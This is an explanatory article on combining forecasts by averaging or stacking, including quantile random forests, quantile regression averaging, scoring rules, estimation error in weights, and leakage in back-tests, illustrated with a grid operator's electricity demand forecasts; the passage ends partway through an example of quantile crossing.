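# Stacking forecasts with quantile random forests: when a learned combination beats a simple average and when it does worse

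## Combining forecasts: the task and how it is scored

Forecast combination turns several forecasts of one quantity into a single forecast. The forecasts may come from statistical models, machine-learning models or people, and the usual way to combine them is to average them. *Stacking* replaces the average with a second model, the *stacker*, which learns from past forecasts and their outcomes. One possible stacker is the *quantile random forest*, a large collection of decision trees that estimates a whole distribution of outcomes, so it can supply both a single number and a range around it.

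The operator of an electricity grid has to combine forecasts every day. Suppose sixteen models forecast tomorrow's demand for each hour, as in the experiments in *Stacking for Probabilistic Short-term Load Forecasting* (Dudek, 2024), and their forecasts for 6 p.m. range from 19.1 to 21.4 gigawatts. To decide how many power stations to run and how much capacity to hold in reserve, the operator needs a single forecast for that hour and an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the actual demand.

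Even if one model has the best record, the other fifteen may still improve the forecast. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, advised against discarding the weaker forecast when the aim is accuracy, because it "nearly always contains some useful independent information". One model may use a temperature reading that another lacks, or two models may use the same readings but assume a different relationship between temperature and demand. Bates and Granger were more cautious about the second case, where the combination can be more accurate than the better of the two forecasts but need not be.

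### The terms

Each of the sixteen models is a *base forecaster*, and so is a human expert whose forecast enters the combination. A *point forecast* is a single number, such as 20.0 gigawatts.

The *forecast horizon* is the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it concerns. A forecast issued at noon today for six tomorrow evening has a horizon of 30 hours. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of work, uses the notation ŷ(T+h|T) for a forecast of the value at time T+h, h steps ahead, given the information available at time T. The horizon limits the data a stacker can train on, because the most recent forecasts don't have outcomes yet. At noon today, for example, the operator has the forecast made at noon yesterday for six this evening, but not the outcome.

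A *quantile* is a level that the outcome stays at or below with a stated probability. If the 0.95 quantile of demand at six is 21.5 gigawatts, demand has a 95% chance of being 21.5 or less. Let F(y|x) be the probability that the outcome is at most y when the predictors take the values x. Meinshausen (2006), in *Quantile Regression Forests*, defines the quantile at level τ as the smallest y for which F(y|x) is at least τ. In stacking, the predictors x are the base forecasts, sixteen numbers in the operator's case.

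A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. The usual 90% interval runs from the 0.05 quantile to the 0.95 quantile, which leaves a 5% chance of a miss on each side. A good method lets the interval's width vary from case to case. In Meinshausen's example of next-day ozone levels, the forecast is up to five times more accurate on some days than on others.

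The range of the sixteen point forecasts, from 19.1 to 21.4, measures how much they differ and is not a prediction interval. If all sixteen models rely on the same wrong weather forecast, their forecasts can be close together and all be far from actual demand. The operator has to look at past errors to learn how far demand tends to be from the forecasts.

Those past errors come from the *combination window*, the past forecasts and outcomes used to fit the weights or the stacker. The combined forecasts are scored on the *test window*, a later period not used in fitting. Dudek began the training data on 1 January and scored the combinations on 100 test hours. The separation matters more for a stacker than for an average, because a flexible stacker can reproduce the combination window almost perfectly and still forecast badly. An average has nothing to fit, so its score on old data isn't inflated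 by fitting.

### Scoring a point forecast

Write x for the forecast and y for the outcome. The two most common scores are

squared error = (x − y)²

absolute error = |x − y|

If the operator's combined forecast is 20.0 gigawatts and demand turns out to be 20.6, the squared error is 0.36 and the absolute error is 0.6. Researchers average either score over all cases in the test window. They often report the square root of the mean squared error, which is in gigawatts.

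The choice between squared error and absolute error changes which forecast is best. Suppose the sixteen forecasts were the same in each of five past hours, and demand in those hours was 18, 19, 20, 21 and 27 gigawatts. A forecast of 21, the mean, has the lowest average squared error over those hours, and a forecast of 20, the median, has the lowest average absolute error.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
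|---|---|---|
| 21 (the mean) | 10 | 2.4 |
| 20 (the median) | 11 | 2.2 |

For any set of outcomes, the mean gives the lowest expected squared error and the median gives the lowest expected absolute error. For squared error, the expected score of a forecast x is the variance of the outcome plus (x − mean)². The forecast doesn't affect the variance, so the score is lowest when x equals the mean. For absolute error, raising the forecast by a tiny step increases the error by that step for every outcome below the forecast and reduces it by the same step for every outcome above. Raising the forecast therefore helps as long as more outcomes lie above it than below, and the expected error is lowest when half lie on each side, which is the median. The distance to each outcome doesn't matter, which is why the hour at 27 gigawatts raises the mean but not the median.

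Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, used a simulation to show how misleading a score can be when it doesn't suit the forecast. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the prices and always forecasts the true mean. The "optimist" forecasts 5 every day, and the "pessimist" forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, at 0.96 against 0.97. This happens because absolute error is suited to forecasts of the median, and the prices are so skewed that each day's median is 0.455 times the mean. If the statistician uses the same knowledge to forecast the median, the absolute error falls to 0.86.

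Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either which score will be used or which feature of the distribution to report. The same applies to stacking, because a stacker that minimises squared error estimates the mean. Comparing forecasts on absolute error then puts it at a disadvantage against a combination that estimates the median. This doesn't matter when the distribution is symmetric, since the mean and median are then equal, but demand with occasional spikes is not symmetric.

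Businesses often prefer the absolute percentage error, |x − y| / y. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting collected, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it, and no more than 10% used squared error. Dividing by the outcome penalises an error of a given size more when the outcome is small, so this score favours forecasts below the median. The effect should be small for grid demand, which never comes close to zero, but in the simulated asset market it was large enough that the pessimist scored far better than the statistician.

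### Scoring quantiles and intervals

A quantile forecast needs a lopsided score, because a good forecast of the 0.95 quantile should lie above the outcome nineteen times in twenty. The *pinball loss* provides one. For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ,

pinball loss = τ × (y − q) if y is above q

pinball loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is at or below q

If the forecast for the 0.95 quantile is 21.5 gigawatts and demand reaches 21.9, the loss is 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. If demand is 21.1, the miss is just as large but the loss is only 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. As in the earlier argument about tiny steps, raising q by one step adds 1 − τ times the step to the loss if the outcome lies below q, and subtracts τ times the step if it lies above. These changes balance on average when the outcome has probability τ of lying below q, so the true quantile gets the best expected score. At τ = 0.5 the pinball loss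 is half the absolute error, and the best forecast is again the median.

For intervals the plainest measure is *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside:

coverage = number of outcomes inside their intervals / number of intervals

If 84 of 100 test hours fall inside their 90% intervals, coverage is 84%, and the intervals look too narrow. But the coverage of even perfect 90% intervals would vary by about 3 percentage points between sets of only 100 independent hours, since √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03. Errors in neighbouring hours tend to be similar, which makes the measured coverage even less certain.

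Coverage also has a deeper weakness, which is that it ignores width. A forecaster who states an absurdly wide interval for nine hours and an absurdly narrow one for the tenth will have a coverage of about 90% and be of no use to anyone. The *Winkler score*, also called the interval score, puts width and misses into one number. For an interval from l to u that should miss with probability α,

Winkler score = (u − l), if y lies inside the interval

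Winkler score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearer end), if y lies outside

For a 90% interval, α is 0.10, so each gigawatt by which demand falls outside the interval adds 20 to the score. An interval from 19.0 to 21.0 scores 2.0 if demand is 20.6. If demand is 21.3, the score is 2.0 + 20 × 0.3 = 8.0.

Suppose three methods each miss by half a gigawatt whenever they miss, which adds 10 to the score. A method with intervals 2.0 gigawatts wide and 90% coverage averages 2.0 + 0.10 × 10 = 3.0. A cautious method with a width of 3.0 and 96% coverage averages 3.4, and an overconfident one with a width of 1.2 and 75% coverage averages 3.7. The score penalizes intervals that are too wide as well as those that are too narrow. The Winkler score equals the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends of the interval, multiplied by 2/α, so a method that estimates the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles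 well will also do well on the Winkler score without any special training for intervals.

Lower is better for all of these scores except coverage, which should match the stated probability. An influential 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery uses the opposite convention, in which higher scores are better, but most of the more recent work uses the one followed here, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

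### From averaging to stacking

Wang and colleagues trace the idea of combining forecasts back at least to Francis Galton, who visited an ox-weighing competition in 1906 and found that the average of 787 guesses was very close to the true weight. The modern field began at the end of the 1960s. Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, set the weights from each set's past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, gives equal credit to Reid's work from 1968 and 1969. In 1984 Granger and Ramanathan estimated the weights by ordinary regression of past outcomes on past forecasts, which Wang and colleagues regard as the simplest form of stacking. Statisticians were meanwhile developing the same idea separately. *Additive stacking for disaggregate electricity demand forecasting*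 (2020) follows earlier authors in dating the combination of several estimators into one to Stone in 1974, at the latest. The name and general scheme of stacking came from Wolpert's *Stacked Generalization* (1992), in which any learning method could act as the combiner. Breiman's stacked regressions of 1996 used only linear combinations with non-negative weights. Meinshausen introduced quantile random forests in 2006 as a general method for estimating quantiles from many predictors, not specifically for combining forecasts. Dudek's experiments use these forests for stacking, with the base forecasts as predictors.

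Wolpert treated the simple average as a stacker that ignores the forecasts' track record, and he called it "extraordinarily dumb". He argued that a cleverer stacker should give better forecasts, perhaps far better, though he conceded in a footnote that there are no guarantees. He expected stacking to work well where the base forecasts are strongly related to the right answer.

Thirty years of results support the simple average more than Wolpert did. Wang and colleagues report that equal weights often outperform more complicated schemes, in both real data and simulations, a finding known as the *forecast combination puzzle*. It is puzzling because a sufficiently flexible stacker could learn to take the average if the average were best, so with unlimited data from an unchanging process it should never do worse. The operator, however, has a limited record, sixteen models that share much of their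 information, and a pattern of demand that shifts over time. What must be true of such data for a trained combination to beat equal weights?

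## Simple averages and convex weights, and why they are hard to beat

A trained combination beats equal weights when better weights would reduce the error by more than estimating them adds. For weighted averages, short calculations give both amounts.

### What an average can and cannot do

The *simple average* of M forecasts is their sum divided by M. A weighted average of the grid operator's sixteen forecasts is

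combined forecast = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

and it is a *convex combination* if no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. The simple average is the convex combination in which every weight is 1/16.

The *median* is the middle forecast, or the midpoint of the middle two when M is even. If a failed sensor makes one of the sixteen models forecast 2 gigawatts when it should forecast 20, the simple average drops by 18/16, or about 1.1 gigawatts, while the median hardly changes. That doesn't make the median more accurate in general. Of the studies Wang and colleagues reviewed, some favour the simple average, some the median and some neither.

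A convex combination lies between the lowest and the highest base forecast. Replacing every forecast in the sum with the highest one can't lower the sum, because no weight is negative, and the new sum equals the highest forecast, because the weights sum to one. The same argument with the lowest forecast gives the other bound. So in any given hour, a convex combination is never further from actual demand than the worst of the sixteen forecasts.

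For squared error there is a stronger guarantee:

squared error of the combination = weighted mean of the squared errors − weighted mean of (forecast − combination)²

If two forecasts are 19 and 21 and demand is 20.5, their squared errors are 2.25 and 0.25, with a mean of 1.25. The equally weighted combination is 20. Its squared error is that mean minus the forecasts' mean squared distance from the combination, or 1.25 − 1 = 0.25. The combination therefore does at least as well as its members do on average, and the improvement is larger when they disagree more.

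Convexity also restricts the combination to the range of the individual forecasts. The operator's forecasts ran from 19.1 to 21.4 gigawatts, so if demand reaches 21.9, every convex combination is at least 0.5 too low. When all the forecasts lie on the same side of the outcome, the absolute error of the simple average equals the average of the individual absolute errors, because no errors cancel. Wang and colleagues note that forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the outcome in the way cancellation requires, since forecasters usually rely on overlapping information and similar methods.

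The European Central Bank's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters contains a large error of this kind. Allayioti, Arioli and colleagues report in *A look back at 25 years of the ECB SPF* that inflation came in far above the panel's forecasts from 2020 to 2022, during the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. About 58 experts answer each round, but their assumptions about such things as oil prices and exchange rates differ relatively little. Errors in these assumptions account for around 80% of the error in one-year-ahead inflation forecasts. Adding another expert with the same view of the oil price would not have helped much.

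A regression can correct an error that the base forecasts share if the error persists. Granger and Ramanathan considered three regressions, the most flexible of which includes a constant and doesn't require the weights to sum to one. If past forecasts were too low on average, the constant raises the combined forecast, possibly above the highest base forecast. However, the constant is one more number to estimate from past data.

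### How much averaging reduces the error

Suppose the M forecasters are unbiased, each has error variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by M² gives the error variance of the average:

σ² × [M + M(M − 1)ρ] / M² = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

Only the second term shrinks as forecasters join. The table gives the error variance of the average as a share of one forecaster's.

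| Correlation of errors | 2 forecasters | 4 forecasters | 16 forecasters | Unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 63% | 53% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 85% | 81% | 80% |

When forecasters' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging sixteen forecasts reduces error variance about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Most of the available improvement comes from the first few forecasts.

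When forecast errors have equal variances and equal correlations, no other weights summing to one give a lower error variance than equal weights. *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) shows that equal weights are also best whenever every row of the error covariance matrix has the same sum, which can happen even if some pairs of forecasters are much more alike than others.

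Equal weights do badly when the forecasters differ greatly in accuracy. Let model A's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 gigawatts and model B's 0.8, with a correlation of 0.8. If a and b are the standard deviations and r is the correlation, the best weight on A is

(b² − r·a·b) / (a² + b² − 2r·a·b)

which comes to 1.28, leaving −0.28 for B. The simple average has an error variance of 0.38, worse than the 0.25 of model A alone, and the best weights reach 0.23. The negative weight is useful because B tends to miss in the same direction as A, only by more. If B's forecast is above A's, both are probably too high, and the combination moves down from A. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give the condition for this: one of the two best weights is negative when the correlation exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which is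 0.625 here. The best convex combination in this example is model A by itself.

### The cost of estimating weights

The operator doesn't know the true variances and correlations and has to infer the weights from past cases. Least squares chooses the weights that would have given the lowest squared error over the combination window. If the weights must sum to one, M forecasters leave k = M − 1 free weights, because the last weight is whatever remains. With the sixteenth model as the reference, the regression is

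y − f₁₆ = w₁(f₁ − f₁₆) + … + w₁₅(f₁₅ − f₁₆) + e

The predictors are the differences between each model's forecast and the reference, and e is the error of the combined forecast. Let V be the variance of e at the best weights. At those weights e is uncorrelated with the differences, because otherwise changing the weights would reduce the variance. Now assume that the forecasters are unbiased, the n past cases are independent, and the errors are jointly normal. Then e is also independent of the differences.

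With only two forecasters there is one free weight and one difference d, with variance s². For a given set of past differences, the estimated weight varies around the best weight with variance V divided by the sum of the n squared differences. In a new case, the mistake in the weight is multiplied by a new difference, whose expected square is s². The expected squared error therefore rises by

V × s² × average of 1/(d₁² + … + dₙ²)

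For normal differences that average is 1/[s²(n − 2)], so the increase is V/(n − 2). The scale of the differences cancels because when forecasters nearly agree, the weight is harder to estimate but a mistake in it matters less.

With k free weights the same steps use matrices. Let S be the covariance matrix of the k differences and D the table of their past values, with n rows and k columns. The increase is V times the average trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of S(DᵀD)⁻¹. For normal data the average of (DᵀD)⁻¹ is S⁻¹/(n − k − 1), and S times S⁻¹ is the identity matrix, whose trace is k. So

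extra expected squared error = V × k/(n − k − 1)

as long as n is greater than k + 1. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) contains this proof for least-squares regression with normal predictors in general. As a share of V, the cost is:

| Past cases | 2 forecasters | 4 forecasters | 16 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.6% | 12% | 107% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.1% | 18% |
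| 4,000 | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.4% |

With sixteen forecasters and 30 past cases, estimated weights more than double the expected squared error of the best weights. A simpler approximation, k/n, would put the increase at only 50%. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) explains that k/n applies when the predictors are treated as fixed and the error is measured on the same cases. In new cases the differences between the forecasts change, which matters a great deal when the record is short.

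The simple average has no error from estimating weights, but its expected squared error exceeds V by some fraction g. Estimated weights win on average if k/(n − k − 1) is less than g, so n must exceed k + 1 + k/g. For sixteen forecasters, a gap of 10% between equal and best weights requires more than 166 past cases, a gap of 5% more than 316, and a gap of 1% more than 1,516. An operator with hourly data collects 4,000 cases in less than six months, although correlated errors and changing demand make the record less informative than its length suggests. A quarterly economic survey needs more than 40 years to collect 166 cases.

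Requiring the weights to be non-negative reduces the error that comes from estimating them. When forecasts are very similar, least squares can fit the past slightly better with a weight of 3 on one model and −2 on its near twin, and these extreme weights cause much of the added error on new cases. Non-negative weights that sum to one must each lie between 0 and 1. This restriction increases the error if the best weights include a negative one, but in the example of models A and B the error variance rose only from 0.23 to 0.25. Wang and colleagues cite experiments from 1992 in which non-negative weights were at least as accurate as the simple average and more accurate than the other regression weights.

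### Explanations of the combination puzzle

Stock and Watson named the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, but researchers had found long before then that equal weights work well. Results from some large benchmarks now cast doubt on how general that finding is.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to error in estimating the weights. This is clearest when the best weights are equal, because estimating them cannot improve the forecast. The estimated combination's mean squared error is then higher than the simple average's by roughly the average squared distance between their forecasts. Smith and Wallis supported this explanation with a small simulation and a reanalysis of forecasts that Stock and Watson had studied. They also recommended ignoring the correlations between forecasters when estimating weights. This leaves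 fewer quantities to estimate and makes each forecaster's weight proportional to the inverse of its past mean squared error, so no weight is negative. In the Stock and Watson data, however, the advantage of the simple average was too small to matter in practice.

Claeskens and colleagues objected to deriving the best weights as if they were fixed and then plugging in estimates. Estimated weights are random, and they can be correlated with the forecasts because an analyst usually computes both from the same data. The combination can then be biased even if every base forecast is unbiased. If the weights are independent of the forecasts, the bias disappears, but estimation still increases the variance. For a combination of two forecasts, the increase is the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the forecasts. The usual proof that the optimal combination is at least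 as good as each of its members therefore doesn't hold when the weights are estimated.

Their simulation suggests that the variance matters far more than the bias. In each of a million runs, they estimated the weight from 30 observations of an artificial series and combined two forecasts, one based on the latest value and one on the value before it. The squared bias was negligible throughout. When the two forecasts were about equally accurate, estimating the optimal weight raised the error variance by 3–4%, close to the 3.6% in the table above. Weights that ignored the correlation added almost nothing to the error variance in most of these cases. But when one forecast had more than twice the error variance of the other, both kinds of estimated weights beat the simple average by about 15%.

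Estimation error of a few percent can explain the puzzle only if the possible gain is also small. Elliott and Liao examined the size of that gain using forecasts of real GDP from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2019. Forecasters who had answered in the same periods tended to have similar error variances, and every pair had positively correlated errors. On data not used in fitting, the simple average beat estimated weights in about half of the 6,648 groups of three forecasters.

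Elliott and Liao then drew random correlation tables with these features, setting the variance of the outcome's unpredictable part equal to that of each forecaster's own errors. In the vast majority of draws, knowing the best weights would have improved on the simple average by less than 5%. With seven forecasters and 100 past cases, nearly all the gains were smaller than the expected loss of accuracy from estimating the weights, and with 200 cases 90% still were. The unpredictable part of the outcome makes the weights harder to estimate because it adds noise to the regression that no choice of weights can reduce.

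Under their restrictions, the average does worst when a few forecasters make independent errors and many others are near-copies of one another. In one simulation with 100 past cases and eight forecasters, six of them near-copies, the average had a mean squared error of 1.73, compared with 1.61 for least-squares weights. When seven of the eight made independent errors, the average did better, with an error of 1.16 compared with 1.23 for least squares. An operator whose sixteen models include ten versions of the same program is in the first situation, and could fix much of the problem by removing duplicates before averaging.

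*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) treats estimation error and changes in the process behind the data as valid but incomplete explanations for why the simple average is hard to beat. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that the usual statistical tests favour the average because they have little power to detect better weights. They simulated two forecasts where the best weight on one was 0.25, using half of the data to fit the models and weights and half to test them. With any sample below 1,000, the test rejected equal weights less than half the time. A study that finds "no significant improvement over the average" may therefore have missed a real one. They propose fitting the base models and the weights together in one step. A stacker can't do that, because its forecasts come from finished models or from people.

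### Tests on expert forecasts

Weights are hard to estimate from the euro-area survey because it has dozens of forecasters and only four rounds a year. Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, tried trimmed means, weights based on past performance, least-squares weights, principal components (which compress the panel into a few common movements) and Bayesian shrinkage (which pulls estimated weights towards a value chosen in advance). For GDP growth and unemployment, few of these beat the simple average on later data. The results for inflation were better, but when many methods are tried, some will win by luck. After correcting for this, they cautioned against assuming that the improvements would last. An earlier version, Kenny, Genre and colleagues (2010), *Combining the forecasts in the ECB survey of professional forecasters*, described the improvement for inflation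 as significant even after such a correction.

Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012), in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, tested convex weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, on 63 forecasters from the same survey. They re-estimated the weights each quarter on the latest five years of data, about twenty rounds. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution with more forecasters than rounds, but convex weights remained usable. For inflation, they reduced the mean squared error from 0.84 with equal weights to 0.77, a statistically significant improvement of about 8%. For GDP growth, they did slightly worse than equal weights, at 2.80 against 2.76, a difference that could easily be chance.

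Only two to five forecasters received any weight for inflation, and one to six for GDP, and the selection could change from quarter to quarter. Conflitti and colleagues called the gains "rather modest" and suggested that the forecasts may have been too similar for weighting to matter much. Their experiment shows that a short record needn't rule out estimated weights if the constraints are strong enough. It is weaker evidence that the method identifies the best experts, because the selection can shift so easily.

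### Averaging whole distributions

There are two common ways to average the base forecasters' distributions, and they give intervals of different widths. *Quantile averaging* averages the forecasters' values at a given probability, so the combined 0.95 quantile is the average of their 0.95 quantiles. *Probability averaging*, also called the linear pool, averages the probabilities they assign at a given value. If one model gives demand a 90% chance of staying below 21 gigawatts and another gives it 70%, the pool gives 80%.

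Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, describe the assumption behind each method. Quantile averaging treats the distributions as uncertain estimates of a single true one, so disagreement between them is noise to cancel. The linear pool treats them as alternative accounts of the future, each with some probability of being right, and keeps the disagreement. The two combined distributions have the same mean, but the variance of the quantile average is never larger than that of the pool, which is

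variance of the pool = weighted mean of the variances + weighted variance of the means

Take two models that forecast demand with normal distributions, both with a standard deviation of 0.5 gigawatts, and give them equal weights.

| Means of the two models | 90% interval, quantile average | 90% interval, linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 and 20.5 | 19.18 to 20.82 (width 1.64) | 18.86 to 21.14 (width 2.28) |
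| 19.0 and 21.0 | 19.18 to 20.82 (width 1.64) | 18.36 to 21.64 (width 3.28) |

The width of the quantile-averaged interval is always the average of the individual widths, while the pool's interval widens as the models' forecasts move apart.

Which method gives better coverage depends on the base forecasters. If their intervals are already about right, the pool widens them too much by adding the disagreement between forecasters. Shandross and colleagues report this tendency in short-term forecasts of infectious disease. For longer-term projections of COVID-19, where the models tended to be overconfident, a trimmed version of the pool worked best. The main short-term COVID-19 ensemble took the median of the models' quantiles at each level because it was less sensitive to individual models whose performance changed. Ke, Taylor and Meng (2025) found that one method can be better in the tails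 and the other in the centre of the same distribution, and proposed a combination that moves gradually between the two (*Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*).

Because the weights are convex, the upper end of the combined interval under either method lies between the lowest and highest of the forecasters' upper ends. If all of them are too low, the combined one is too low as well. In the euro-area survey, aggregate uncertainty is calculated as in the pool, by adding disagreement to average individual uncertainty. It has risen since the financial crisis, but Allayioti and colleagues found that outcomes still landed in the tails of the forecasters' distributions too often.

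## How a stacker is trained on past forecasts

To train a stacker, the operator needs many past cases in which every model issued its forecast before anyone knew the outcome. An archive of real forecasts is the best source, and it is the only one for human experts, because they can't reliably say now what they would have predicted then. For statistical models, the operator can also recreate past forecasts by fitting each model only to the data that existed at the time.

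### The rolling procedure

Suppose the operator has one calendar year of hourly demand.

1. Fit the sixteen models to the data from January to June.
2. Use them to forecast every hour of July at the usual horizon, and record the forecasts.
3. Move the cut-off to the end of July, refit the models and record forecasts for August. Repeat until the record reaches the end of December.
4. Pair the sixteen forecasts for each hour with the demand that followed. July to December gives 184 × 24 = 4,416 cases.
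5. Fit the stacker to these cases.
6. Refit the sixteen models to the whole year, make new forecasts and pass them through the stacker.

In *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025) use the same scheme with blocks as long as the forecast horizon. More blocks give the stacker more training cases, but each one requires refitting every base model. The test window comes after all of these data. In *Advances in probabilistic forecasting*, Weron (2015) used seven months of electricity prices to fit six models, four weeks to fit the combination and 26 weeks to score its intervals.

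The final refit creates a small mismatch, because the models behind the July forecasts had six months of data and the refitted ones have twelve. If a flexible model has improved a lot with the extra data, the stacker will give it less weight than it should. Fitting the models to a window of fixed length avoids this but discards old data. The combination window involves a similar choice. Wang and colleagues note that a rolling window handles structural change better, but weights become noisy if it is too short.

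### Why the stacker needs out-of-sample forecasts

Recording each model's fitted values for the hours it was trained on would take much less computation, but these *in-sample* forecasts make an overfitted model look excellent. Suppose there are only two models. Model A is a regression of demand on temperature. Model B finds the past hour with the most similar weather and time of day and repeats its demand. For an hour in B's training data, the most similar hour is that hour itself, so B's forecast is always exactly right.

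| Hours | Errors of A (gigawatts) | Errors of B (gigawatts) | Mean squared error of A | Mean squared error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to fit the models | 0.4, −0.4, 0.4, −0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Later | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.25 | 1 |

A stacker trained on the first row puts all its weight on B, and its mean squared error in the later hours is 1. The errors in the second row are uncorrelated, so the best weights are inversely proportional to the mean squared errors, which gives 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. In further hours with errors like these, those weights would have a mean squared error of 0.8² × 0.25 + 0.2² × 1 = 0.20, and equal weights would have 0.31. In-sample training therefore makes the stacker's error about three times that of the simple average. A stacker that estimates intervals would do even worse, because B's perfect record implies an interval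 of zero width.

In-sample errors can still be useful when they aren't used to choose between models. Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, built distributions around the forecasts of three simple statistical models, one model at a time, on 14,407 monthly series. They rescaled the in-sample errors to match the uncertainty that each model's formula implied for future forecasts. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and method, in-sample errors gave better distributions than out-of-sample errors. Rescaling works for a model with a few coefficients and a known error formula, but it would not help with model B, whose in-sample errors are all zero.

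### Leakage

*Leakage* occurs when a method learns from information that nobody had at the forecast date. It makes the method perform better in a back-test than it will in real use. Leakage can enter a stacker through both the base forecasts and the stacker's own training cases.

Outcomes that were still unknown when a forecast was made are the easiest information to include in the training data by mistake. When the operator forecasts at noon for six tomorrow evening, demand at six this evening is still unknown, but a back-test that holds out only the hour being forecast would train the stacker on it. Errors on neighbouring days tend to be similar, so this would give the stacker valuable information that it wouldn't have in real use. At longer horizons, more of the past forecasts have no outcomes yet and can't be used for training. In a quarterly survey of one-year-ahead forecasts, this excludes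 roughly the last four rounds, which is a large loss if there are only twenty.

Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, guard against this by giving all their models the same information cutoff. They forecast all of the next day's British electricity prices using only what is known at 09:20, before the auction that sets them.

Revised data cause a less obvious leak. Statistical offices revise GDP for years after the first estimate, so if a researcher recreates a 2015 forecast from today's GDP series, the model receives figures that didn't exist in 2015. The operator faces the same problem with temperature. The archive holds measured temperatures, but a real forecast for tomorrow has to use a weather forecast. Recreating past forecasts from measured temperatures makes the temperature-dependent models look too accurate, and the stacker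 then gives them too much weight. Storing every input as it stood on each forecast date prevents this. If the outcome itself is revised, the researcher must also decide which release the forecasts are meant to predict.

The way the data are split can also leak future information into training. For data without a time order, *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) divides the cases at random into five groups and forecasts each group with models fitted to the other four. With hourly demand, that would let a model forecast Tuesday after training on Monday and Wednesday.

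### How much freedom to give the stacker

Once the training cases are ready, the operator chooses a type of stacker. A simple way to compare types is to check what each forecasts when every base forecast is 100.

| Stacker | Forecast when every base forecast is 100 | Can remove a shared bias and leave the range | Can favour different forecasters in different conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex weights | 100 | No | No |
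| Linear weights with an intercept | Intercept + 100 × sum of weights | Yes | No |
| Quantile regression averaging (a linear regression for each quantile) | The same formula, with different numbers for each quantile | Yes | No |
| FFORMA (convex weights that depend on features of the series) | 100 | No | Yes |
| Free nonlinear function | Any number | Yes | Yes |

Convex weights are the most restricted and a common default. *Forecasting Time Series*, the documentation of the open-source forecasting library AutoGluon, describes a greedy method for finding them. It starts with no models and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the score on held-out data. A model can be added more than once, and after 100 additions a model chosen 30 times has a weight of 0.30. Fakoor and colleagues also consider separate convex weights for each quantile, so a model that forecasts the upper quantiles well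 can get more weight there.

### Linear weights with an intercept

The least restricted of Granger and Ramanathan's regressions is

combined forecast = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + b₁₆f₁₆

with no condition on the coefficients. If all sixteen models have forecast 0.5 gigawatts too low since a large factory opened, an intercept of 0.5 with weights that sum to one corrects the error. According to Wang and colleagues, Granger and Ramanathan preferred this regression to weights that sum to one, whether or not the base forecasts are biased.

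The same freedom can make forecasts worse in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose demand stayed near 20 gigawatts throughout the combination window and the regression found an intercept of 4 and weights that sum to 0.8. When every model forecasts 20, the combination is 4 + 0.8 × 20 = 20, the same as a simple average. But in a heatwave, when every model forecasts 25, the combination is only 24, whereas any convex weights would give 25. The combination window contained almost no evidence for choosing between the regression and the simple average, because they agree near 20.

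### Quantile regression averaging

*Quantile regression averaging* (QRA), which Nowotarski and Weron introduced in 2015, uses the same regression to produce quantiles. For the quantile at level τ,

combined quantile = b₀(τ) + b₁(τ)f₁ + … + b₁₆(τ)f₁₆

Quantile regression averaging (QRA) chooses the coefficients that minimize total pinball loss over the combination window. The base forecasters need to supply only point forecasts, because the regression uses past outcomes to estimate how far each quantile should lie above or below those forecasts. The top two teams in the price track of a 2014 energy forecasting competition used variants of QRA.

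Each quantile has its own regression, and nothing links them. *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging* estimates 99 percentiles this way, which would mean 99 × 17 = 1,683 coefficients for the operator's sixteen models. Separate regressions can also give quantiles in the wrong order, a problem known as *quantile crossing*. Take two models and these fitted equations:

0.90 quantile = 1.0 + 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂

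0.95 quantile = 1.4 + 0.8f₁ + 0.2f₂

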